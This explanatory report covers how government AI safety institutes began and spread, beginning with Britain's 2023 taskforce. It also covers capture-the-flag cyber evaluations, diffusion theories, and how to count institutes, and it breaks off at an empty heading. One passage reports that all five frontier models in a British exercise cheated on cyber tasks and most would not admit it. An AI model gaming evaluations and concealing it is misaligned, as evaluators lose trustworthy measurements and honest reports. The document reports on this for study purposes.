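# How Government AI Safety Institutes Spread Around the World

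## The first institute and what it was built to do

An AI safety institute is a technical body that a government runs or mandates to study and test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and failures. The United Kingdom opened the first one on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own that week, Japan followed in February 2024, and within three years about a dozen governments had set up or named something similar. Official names vary, and some have changed. The British body, for example, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Why so many governments chose the same kind of body is disputed, and any explanation has to start with the British institute's purpose.

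### From taskforce to institute

The first institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for it on 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A foundation model is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text, images or other data and has many different uses. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* described a body that would spend its money on model infrastructure and public service procurement, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities and adopt the technology widely. Safety was a secondary aim, included mostly because businesses and the public would need to trust AI enough to use it. The government modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had worked quickly and had the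 authority to make its own decisions.

Within two months, the emphasis moved toward safety. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak at Downing Street to discuss AI (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual survey of the field, chair of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a summit planned for later that year. By then, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

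The department that housed the taskforce employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but when Hogarth arrived only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years his researchers had spent on frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported more than 50 such years on 7 September, and Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 by the end of October. Years of experience are a crude measure of what a team can do, but the choice of measure shows that the government thought people were what it lacked. The government also renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the body's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

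*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), which announced the institute on 26 October, shows most clearly what worried the government. Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks and fraud. In the most extreme and least likely case, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this last risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

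Sunak's case for a state testing body was roughly that the only people testing AI models for safety were the companies building them, and the public should not rely on those companies "marking their own homework". They were competing to build the best models first, and even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of. He slightly overstated the companies' monopoly on testing, since ARC Evals, a nonprofit that became one of the taskforce's partners, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing models before release. But Sunak also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, which applied to nonprofits as well as companies. Testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon requires knowledge about weapons that states keep secret. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan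 (2023) added that private parties could face legal consequences for running such tests.

Sunak argued that the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, so it should build up its own expertise first. That is a reasonable argument for hiring technical staff, but it also suited a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. In the same speech, Sunak advertised the country's tax and visa regimes to them.

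The Bletchley Park meeting, on 1 and 2 November, was the first global summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that AI poses significant risks. They also agreed to commission a shared scientific report on the state of the evidence, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hogarth (2024) highlighted two further outcomes in *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's third progress report. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and British ministers decided to put the taskforce on a long-term basis as the AI Safety Institute.

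The institute took over the taskforce's researchers, its chair and its safety work. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national AI capabilities, went to policy teams in the department. The safety work therefore became permanent, although the April announcement had treated it as secondary. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore, and included warm statements from Japan and Canada, which both later set up institutes. Germany said only that it was "interestedly taking notice".

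The UK government set out the institute's purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise", so that a sudden advance in AI capabilities would not catch Britain or the rest of the world unprepared. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not regulate, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or certify any system as safe.

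### A frontier model and a test of one

In October 2023 GO-Science, the British government's science office, used the word "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition is relative, so the frontier moves as models improve. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model can thus leave the frontier in well under a year, so a body that tests frontier models has to keep testing new ones.

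An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To find out whether a model could help somebody break into computer systems, for example, officials can use a "capture the flag" exercise, a format familiar from security competitions. The institute used this format in its first published round of results, in May 2024. The evaluators hide a short string of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by solving a problem, such as exploiting a weak encryption scheme. They give the model written instructions, a command line, a file editor and a place to run code, and leave it to work. Marking is easy because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. In the May 2024 round, each model got three attempts at a challenge and passed if it succeeded once.

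The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reports how a set of publicly available models did on 83 problems written for high-school students and 12 for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school problems. On the university problems, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program file did, but made no further progress. Because all these problems were public, their solutions might have been in the models' training data, so the institute's experts wrote ten new ones and kept them private. The models did about as well on those, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

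From one round of tests like this, a minister learns only that in spring 2024 publicly available models had roughly the hacking skills of a good school student. The value comes from repeating similar tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. By spring 2026 it was reporting that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. A government with its own series of measurements can see a capability coming before criminals use it, which is what "minimise surprise" means in practice.

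The institute's measurements can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or more skilful prompting, and the institute accepts that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models in one British exercise cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that completes a task by cheating has not shown the skill the evaluators meant to measure, although the cheating itself is worth knowing about. The institute was careful about the limits of its results from the start and wrote in 2024 that they offered no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

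### The "first wave"

By the autumn of 2024 there were enough of these bodies to compare. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute and singled out the British, American and Japanese ones as a first wave. On their account the three had the following in common:

- They were safety-focused: their mandate was the safety of advanced AI, and other ministries and agencies kept the rest of AI policy.
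- They were governmental, which gave them public money, a claim to act in the public interest and some access to sensitive information.
- They were technical, with specialists at the core of the staff.
- They had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it kept the institutes small and out of political fights.

The same account gives the institutes three functions: research, standards and cooperation. All three involved evaluations. The institutes were to develop the science of testing models and making them safer, turn what they learned into guidelines and protocols that industry could follow, and link governments, companies and academics at home and abroad.

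This list differs slightly from the British government's own 2023 list, which had no separate heading for standards. In Britain, a hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, was responsible for setting AI standards. The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Japanese one planned to examine evaluation methods and create standards but said it would do no research and development. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The three bodies therefore resembled one another more in form and stated purpose than in the work they did, and the definition rests partly on their plans.

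A safety institute differs from both a regulator and a standards body. A regulator makes or enforces binding rules and can penalise those who break them. The EU's AI Office does this under the AI Act, but it also has a safety unit and evaluates models, so Araujo and colleagues place it alongside the first wave rather than in it. The British institute can only ask companies for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, three years after its launch, the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, brings interested parties together to agree on common rules and methods, and it moves slowly because so many of them have a say. An institute can test a model before its release and report the results to ministers,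 though its methods may take years to enter a standard, if they ever do.

The institute perhaps most resembles a university laboratory, and it took one of its first research directors from Oxford. But academics rarely see unreleased models or classified knowledge about weapons. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* described the taskforce's aim as building capacity inside government for safety research that was then possible only in industry. Institute staff give up some academic freedom, since they answer to ministers and withhold the details of their most sensitive tests.

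Araujo and colleagues record early complaints that the institutes were too specialised and neglected fairness or national competitiveness, that they duplicated the work of standards bodies, and that they were too close to the companies whose models they tested. Governments considering an institute therefore had reasons to hesitate, or at least to build something different.

Other governments seem to have followed quickly. Around the time of the British launch, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, already listed Britain, the United States and Singapore as countries with new national bodies for testing AI. A year later Hogarth, writing for the AI Security Institute, counted ten equivalents in an international network. Araujo and colleagues call the institute one of the first models of AI governance, perhaps the first, that different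 governments adopted in a similar form. They also write that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave bodies, but they leave why institutes emerged outside the scope of their brief.

Any of several different processes could have produced much the same list of institutes by the end of 2024. Governments may have copied Britain because it was a respected country with a fashionable new institution. They may have acted together after making promises to one another at the same summits. Some may have looked at what the British testers found and judged such findings worth having, although the United States and Japan cannot have relied on the published results, since they acted before the first of them appeared in May 2024. Or each government may have responded separately to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it, and would have built a testing body even if Britain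 had done nothing.

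## How emulation, learning and coordination differ

Political scientists faced a similar puzzle before AI safety institutes existed. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, and governments in rich and poor countries alike took up privatisation. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on these changes, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked whether each government had decided independently or in response to others. They call it policy diffusion when a government's decisions systematically depend on other governments' earlier decisions, and they describe four mechanisms that could produce it: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. They don't include coordination because they think of diffusion as something that nobody organises.

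### Learning

In this sense, a government learns when new evidence or a new theory changes its beliefs or its confidence in them. It looks to other countries for data about what a policy does.

The strictest version is Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with a probability and revises it according to how well each hypothesis explains the new evidence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a state testing body can find serious flaws in AI models that their makers have missed. Britain opens such a body, and within a year it reports a flaw. The minister reckons that a report like this had a 90% chance of appearing if such bodies work, and a 30% chance if they don't, since the testers might have exaggerated. The new probability that they work is

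(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

The minister might now pay for an institute. If the British body had reported nothing, the same calculation would have lowered the probability to about 6%, and the minister would have learned just as much. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) makes the same point about what it calls lesson-drawing, in which a government can study a foreign programme and decide against it, or combine parts of it with its own ideas. A list of countries with institutes therefore omits governments that learned from institutes abroad and decided not to create one.

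Ministers take shortcuts, and they can learn things that are false. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field (Gilardi 2012), gives the example of Chile, which privatised its pensions in 1981 and then saw savings rise dramatically. Other Latin American governments quickly judged the reform a success, and many adopted similar ones, but the rise in savings later turned out to have mostly other causes. Ministers may also care more about votes than about results. When Gilardi studied cuts to unemployment benefits, he found that right-wing governments responded more to how such cuts had affected other governments' election results, while left-wing governments responded more to the effects of the policy itself. So a minister who founds an institute because the British one proved cheap and popular is also learning, but about cost and popularity rather than about AI.

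### Emulation

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning, which focuses on the action, from emulation, which they call imitation and which focuses on the actor. A child who sees somebody touch a hot burner and then avoids the stove has learned. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without caring how the brother landed, is imitating. A government is emulating if it would have copied almost any new AI body Britain set up.

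In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike. They argued that organisations compete for political power and legitimacy as well as for customers, and identified three sources of similarity: organisations yield to others on which they depend (coercive pressure), copy others when they are unsure what to do (mimetic pressure), and follow ideas their professional staff share about the proper way of doing things (normative pressure). Holzinger and Knill report that DiMaggio and Powell expected copying especially where people understand an innovation poorly and cannot yet see its consequences. Those conditions fairly describe state AI testing in late 2023, when nobody knew what the testers would find or how much access the companies would give them.

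Emulation can be sensible. Copying takes less work than investigating, which makes it more attractive when time is short. A government may also infer that if ten others have an institute, some of them probably had a good reason. That reasoning is already close to learning, and Simmons and colleagues admit that the two blur as learners rely on more shortcuts. The most workable way to distinguish them is to look at whether a government points to who has an institute, which is emulation, or to what an institute has found or achieved, which is learning.

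The influence of experts is the hardest to classify. Simmons and colleagues discuss "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who agree about a problem and its solution, under both learning and emulation. A researcher who advises two governments to set up institutes may be giving them evidence, or may only be passing on a belief that responsible governments have such institutes. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the researcher showed the governments.

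Emulation is also the mechanism most likely to produce institutes in name only. Simmons and colleagues cite research on international treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified these treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries, because the others lacked the resources to implement them.

### Competition and coercion

Competition would mean that a government opened an institute because a rival for AI investment had one and it feared losing companies or researchers. Competition could also lead a government to weaken its institute because a rival left companies alone. Simmons and colleagues point out that competition requires a policy that affects where money goes. An institute that cannot regulate anybody probably affects investment much less than a tax rate does.

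Coercion would mean that a powerful country or an international body made something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, conditional on having an institute. To show that this happened, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted other countries to have institutes, and trace how the pressure reached the government. Softer forms of coercion, in which a powerful country only sets the terms of the discussion, are very hard to tell apart from emulation.

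### Coordination, and a dispute about words

Governments coordinate when they adopt a policy as part of a joint undertaking, such as a summit commitment or a shared network. Whether this counts as diffusion is disputed. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, want to reserve the word for processes marked by "uncoordinated interdependence", in which governments affect one another's choices but nobody arranges the outcome. On this definition, if five governments promised one another at a summit to found institutes and then did so, that would not be diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, exclude coercion for a similar reason, because they take diffusion to imply that no central actor coordinates the spread. Simmons and colleagues (2006) include coercion, although one of their main examples,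 the loan conditions of the International Monetary Fund, involves organised pressure. Beth Simmons co-wrote both the 2005 and the 2006 article, so one of the scholars who proposed the narrower definition has not applied it consistently.

Holzinger and Knill start from a different question. They want to explain convergence, meaning that policies become more similar over time for whatever reason, and they list five causes:

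- imposition, where an outside power forces a policy on a government
- international harmonisation, where governments comply with a shared legal obligation
- regulatory competition
- transnational communication, which includes lesson-drawing and emulation
- independent problem-solving, where governments facing the same problem separately reach similar answers.

In this scheme, an institute that came out of joint action at an AI summit would belong under transnational communication. It would not count as harmonisation, which requires binding law, because the summits produced only statements of intent. Transnational communication could take one of two forms here. In transnational problem-solving, officials and experts from several countries work out a model together and take it home. In international policy promotion, an international body recommends a model, and governments without it come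 under pressure to explain themselves.

Some of the disagreement is resolved by distinguishing diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome, since either can happen without the other. The rest is about how to define diffusion. This report uses the broad definition because it is more practical here. It counts as diffusion any process in which one government's choice changes the probability that another makes the same choice, including coordination. Evidence that summits led governments to create institutes therefore supports diffusion, although it would count against diffusion under the narrow definition, which excludes coordination.

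The broad usage makes it easy to see coordination everywhere, so the term should apply only when a joint promise changed what a government did. It should not apply when a minister had already decided to found an institute and merely saved the announcement for a summit.

Parties can also coordinate without working together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) define coordination as agreeing on common goals and then pursuing them separately, and collaboration as pursuing them jointly. They give the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed, as an example of coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the British and American institutes as an example of collaboration. They acknowledge that academics also disagree on these terms.

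### A common shock

Governments may have responded independently to ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, which all of them heard about, rather than influencing one another as the explanations so far assume. Holzinger and Knill compare this kind of situation to people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying one another.

Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before they can claim diffusion. Rejecting it is difficult. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared two versions of a mathematical model, one in which governments learn only from their own experiments and one in which they also learn from each other's. The results were so similar that, in their view, much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting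 independently.

The design of the institutes gives some evidence of whether governments influenced one another or responded separately to the same problem. Holzinger and Knill expect a shared problem to make policies alike only in very general terms. The alarm of 2023 can explain why governments did something about AI, but they could have passed a law, paid for a university centre or given an existing regulator more staff. It is less obvious why several of them would independently create a small technical body without regulatory powers and call it an AI safety institute. But Holzinger and Knill also expect countries that are already alike to reach similar answers by themselves, and Britain, the United States and Japan are all rich democracies with large technology industries.

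In its pure form, the common shock explanation requires governments not to have known about one another's choices, which no government represented at Bletchley Park could claim. A more believable version is that they knew about the British institute but would have built something like it anyway. The shock and the British example may also both have mattered. Simmons and colleagues observe that governments still have to decide how to respond to a shock, and that other governments' behaviour surely affects what they decide. The release of ChatGPT might explain why so many governments acted when they did, while Britain's example might explain the kind of institute they built.

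### What each explanation predicts

| | Emulation | Learning | Coordination | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a respected country acts, even before there are results | After results appear | Close to summits and joint deadlines | Soon after the shock, whether or not Britain has acted |
| Similarity of design | Close copies, including parts that suit the follower badly | Selective borrowing that drops what failed | A core set by the agreement, with national variations | A similar aim but different kinds of body |
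| Reasons officials state | Joining the leading countries, not being left behind | Particular findings, costs or failures abroad | Promises to partners, a seat in the network | The dangers of AI and needs at home |
| Which countries adopt | Peers and countries with close cultural ties to the leader | Countries able to judge the results and facing similar problems | Signatories and members | Countries most exposed to advanced AI, whatever their ties |
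| What followers do when the leader changes course | Copy the new name or focus without new evidence | Change if the leader's reasons or results apply to them | Change together, or keep to the agreement until members revise it | Change only when risks or politics at home change |

The predictions about who copies whom are among the firmer ones, because the research on this is fairly extensive. Shipan and Volden, for example, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found that larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. If countries behave like cities, governments with many technical staff should learn more and copy less.

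The row on stated reasons gives the weakest evidence, because governments rarely admit to copying. Almost any press release can mention "lessons from our partners", and Holzinger and Knill note that states sometimes cite a foreign model only to justify a conclusion they had already reached. A specific claim, such as an official's statement that a particular British test changed the government's mind, is more useful because researchers can check it.

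The last row extends work that is mostly about adoption, and its prediction for emulation could fail if having a safety institute has become a norm. Gilardi describes a theory in which a new norm spreads slowly until roughly a third of potential adopters have accepted it. After that, conformity brings rewards and the burden of proof shifts to those who object. Past that point, followers might keep their institutes even after Britain lost interest. A dozen institutes are far fewer than a third of the world's countries, but they may well be a third of those that could realistically staff one.

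### An invented country

Imagine a mid-sized democracy called Karsia, a close ally of Britain. Its digital minister attends the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in May 2024, its prime minister signs a promise to cooperate on AI safety science and announces a Karsian AI Safety Institute on the same day. The institute's mission statement repeats the British one almost word for word. The prime minister says Karsia belongs among the leading nations in AI and will work closely with its partners.

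Learning explains this case poorly, because the British institute published its first test results that same month, too late to have shaped the plan. British officials could have shared something privately, but one would expect some trace of that. A common shock does not easily explain the borrowed mission statement. The remaining explanations are emulation and coordination, and Karsia fits both. It is an ally and a signatory, it acted six months after Britain and on the day of a summit, and the prime minister appealed to both prestige and partnership in the speech.

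More facts of the same kind would not help, but evidence of when and why the government funded the institute would. If researchers found a budget request for the institute from February 2024, before anybody had drafted the summit text, the promise could not have caused the decision, and the case for emulation would be much stronger. If they found instead that the finance ministry had refused to pay until the prime minister needed something to announce, then Karsia would have had no institute without the summit, even if its officials had long admired the British one.

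Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. If Karsia made the same change two months later, on its own and without giving a reason, it would seem to be imitating Britain. Coordination would be the better guess if Karsia waited for the members of a shared network to agree on new language.

Both explanations may also be right about different things. The summit may have determined whether and when Karsia founded an institute, while admiration for Britain determined its design. The question "why did Karsia adopt?" combines three others (whether, when and in what form), and each can have a different answer.

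### What a dozen cases can show

Researchers have struggled to separate these mechanisms even with far more data than safety institutes provide. Maggetti and Gilardi examined how 114 articles on policy diffusion, published between 1990 and 2012, measured the mechanisms. By their definitions, a valid measure of learning has to include whether the policy succeeded elsewhere, and one of emulation has to capture how adoption by others makes a policy seem more appropriate.

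Most of the articles fell short. The articles used six common indicators to detect learning 47 times in total, but only 18 of those uses involved a measure of success. Ten relied on geographical closeness and seven on joint membership of an organisation. Closeness and joint membership were also among the most common indicators of emulation, with 11 and 14 of 51 uses, and researchers took a policy's success as a sign of emulation three times. Two researchers could therefore look at the same data and report different mechanisms. Studies of learning and competition became somewhat more consistent after 2008, but studies of emulation did not.

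Shipan and Volden's article shows how this happens even in careful work. They had no direct measure of whether antismoking laws were working in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how widely other cities in the same state had adopted such laws. Other researchers count earlier adopters in much the same way to measure emulation. Shipan and Volden defend their choice by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and that public health research had found them effective. There was no comparable evidence for AI safety institutes in 2024, when the oldest was a year old and most had published little.

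Anyone who studies the institutes by counting faces the same problem. A government that belongs to an international network might be receiving other members' test results, trying to be associated with well-regarded countries, or keeping a promise. The number of earlier institutes is just as ambiguous.

About a dozen institutes are too few to test at least four explanations statistically, because nearly any pattern will fit one of them. The cases are also not independent, which researchers call Galton's problem. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some of them might have taken their customs from a common source. If every institute derives from the British one, the dozen are closer to a single case. Any explanation also has to account for the countries that heard the same warnings and attended the same summits but founded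 no institute, and a list of adopters omits them.

Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, explains that researchers who work without large samples have to establish that diffusion happened and then work out which mechanism was responsible. One common approach is process tracing, or following a single decision through documents, dates and interviews to see what influenced it. This occasionally produces something close to proof. Gilardi retells the story of how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list, which suggests that its government had not studied the list before copying it.

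Few records are that clear, but a dozen cases can still support some conclusions. Dates can rule out explanations, because no government can learn from results that do not yet exist or keep a promise it has not yet made. One well-documented case can show that a mechanism operated at least once, and one clear exception can refute a claim about all the institutes. But these cases cannot show how much of the spread each mechanism caused, so a statement like "emulation explains 60% of adoptions" would be meaningless.

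Britain and the United States changed their institutes in 2025, which helps make up for the small number of cases. The changes meant that most other governments had to make a second decision, even if it was only to do nothing, and this time they could consult published test results. A government that copied Britain in 2024 but ignored it in 2025 is harder to describe as a simple imitator than its institute's founding documents alone would suggest.

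## What counts as a country having an AI safety institute

Researchers can use dates to rule out an explanation only if they agree on which governments adopted an institute and when, and published counts differ. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement, declaring their intent to cooperate on AI safety science. In October, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute. A month later, the Network of institutes started with ten members. Little happened in those months to explain the changes in number. The figures differ because the first counts signatories to a statement of intent, the second counts jurisdictions with something like an institute, and the third counts members of a network.

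Writers easily mistake signing the network agreement for having an institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that ten other countries had set up bodies like Britain's, and they linked to the British government's announcement that leaders had agreed to launch a network. Their figure appears to be a count of the agreement's eleven signatories, minus Britain. Those ten include the EU, which is not a country, and Italy, which had no detailed plans for an institute when it signed.

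### Four rules and four counts

The simplest rule is that a country has an institute if it has a body officially called an AI safety institute, which anyone can check quickly. Six countries qualify as of late 2026: Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, Australia and India. Germany is a seventh if "AI Safety and Security Institute", one of several English names used for its new body, is close enough. Britain and the United States do not qualify, because both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's institute went on testing models after its name changed that February, but a count based on names would treat it as abolished.

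Under a function rule, a jurisdiction counts if its government runs or mandates a body whose job includes evaluating advanced AI models. Nine clearly qualify: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and Germany. Australia and India are doubtful. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the Australian institute would monitor and address risks from AI, ensure that companies comply with Australian law, and advise on new legislation. "Monitor" could mean testing models or reading other people's tests. The Indian government emphasized research suited to Indian languages and data more than testing frontier models.

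Counting the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives a total of ten: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes a meeting in Seoul that July, lists the same members as the founding statement. But a government never needed an institute to join. In its 2024 mission statement, the Network described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, and Kenya's institute is hard to identify. Membership became an even weaker sign of having an institute in December 2025, when, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations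 driven forward*, the members removed the words "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name.

The strictest rule requires proof that an institute is operating, in the form of dated evidence of staff or technical work. Such evidence is often easy to find. The American institute hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and it released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for public comment, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The AI Security Institute reported that, for the Seoul meeting, the Singaporean institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them, the Canadian institute about how much evaluators should disclose, and the French institute about what to test first when time and computing power are short. Nine jurisdictions also pass this rule if a German ministry spokesperson's statement in August 2026 that work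 had begun counts as evidence. Requiring published technical work would lower the count to eight.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Function | Network | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, since February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No, since June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
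| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| India | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Germany | Depends on translation | Yes | No | Yes, on a spokesperson's word |
| **Total** | **6 or 7** | **9 to 11** | **10** | **8 to 11** |

Twelve jurisdictions meet at least one of the four rules. Only Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea meet all four, so the strictest count excludes the United Kingdom and the United States, which set up the first institutes.

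Lists with looser criteria include even more countries. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a second wave that includes Brazil and Israel. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* sets out features and functions for an institute in some detail, but CEBRI is a think tank, so its proposal doesn't show that the Brazilian government has decided to create one.

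The choice of rule also affects which explanation of the spread looks right. If researchers count Network members, coordination will seem important, because every country on their list took part in a joint project. If they count names, they will find more emulation, because the name is the easiest part of an institute to copy. If they require proof of operation, learning will seem more likely, because proof tends to come months after the decision, and later dates leave more time for a government to have learned from British results. The function rule is the best basis for the main count, provided that researchers also record the other three.

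### When each institute began

An institute can have at least three starting dates: when a minister publicly commits to it, when the government formally creates it, and when its staff begin work. The table lists these dates for every jurisdiction that meets at least one rule, in order of announcement. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Jurisdiction | Announced | Formally created | Operating | Host body | Official name |
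|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | 2 November 2023, with the taskforce's staff | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (at founding) | AI Security Institute |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | No separate founding law | February 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート |
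| European Union | 24 January 2024 | 21 February 2024 | 16 June 2024 | European Commission, DG CONNECT | European Artificial Intelligence Office |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute; Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, by designation | May 2024 (the centre itself: June 2022) | Digital Trust Centre | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
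| South Korea | May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 인공지능안전연구소 |
| Kenya | – (Network member from 21 November 2024) | – | – | – | – |
| India | 30 January 2025 | – | – | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 2025, with staff of existing bodies | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security; Directorate General for Enterprise | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle |
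| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Germany | 9 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Early August 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security; Federal Network Agency | AISI Deutschland |

Whether a country is counted from the date it promises an institute or the date it opens one can change what a researcher concludes, as Canada shows. Its government promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 and opened it in November. *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), a policy database entry by an analyst at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives November as the date of the announcement. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, so a researcher relying on the database could conclude that Canada had read them before it decided.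 In fact Canada had already promised the money, although the results may still have influenced what it built.

An even larger error is possible with Singapore, which designated a centre that already existed. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists 1 June 2022 for Singapore in its column for leaders' appointments. The date isn't wrong, but it is unrelated to when Singapore decided to have a safety institute. Using it as an adoption date would put Singapore seventeen months before the Bletchley summit, making it the first adopter and Britain a follower.

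An announcement counts only if it commits the government to setting up an institute, so the Netherlands is not on the list for now, though it may well be the next country added. On 17 September 2026 the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he wanted the country to have an institute as other European countries did, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). Seven weeks later his cabinet sent parliament a letter on AI. By then the government was exploring whether to set up an institute modelled on the British one and expected an advisory report in December, according to Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026).

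### The EU AI Office

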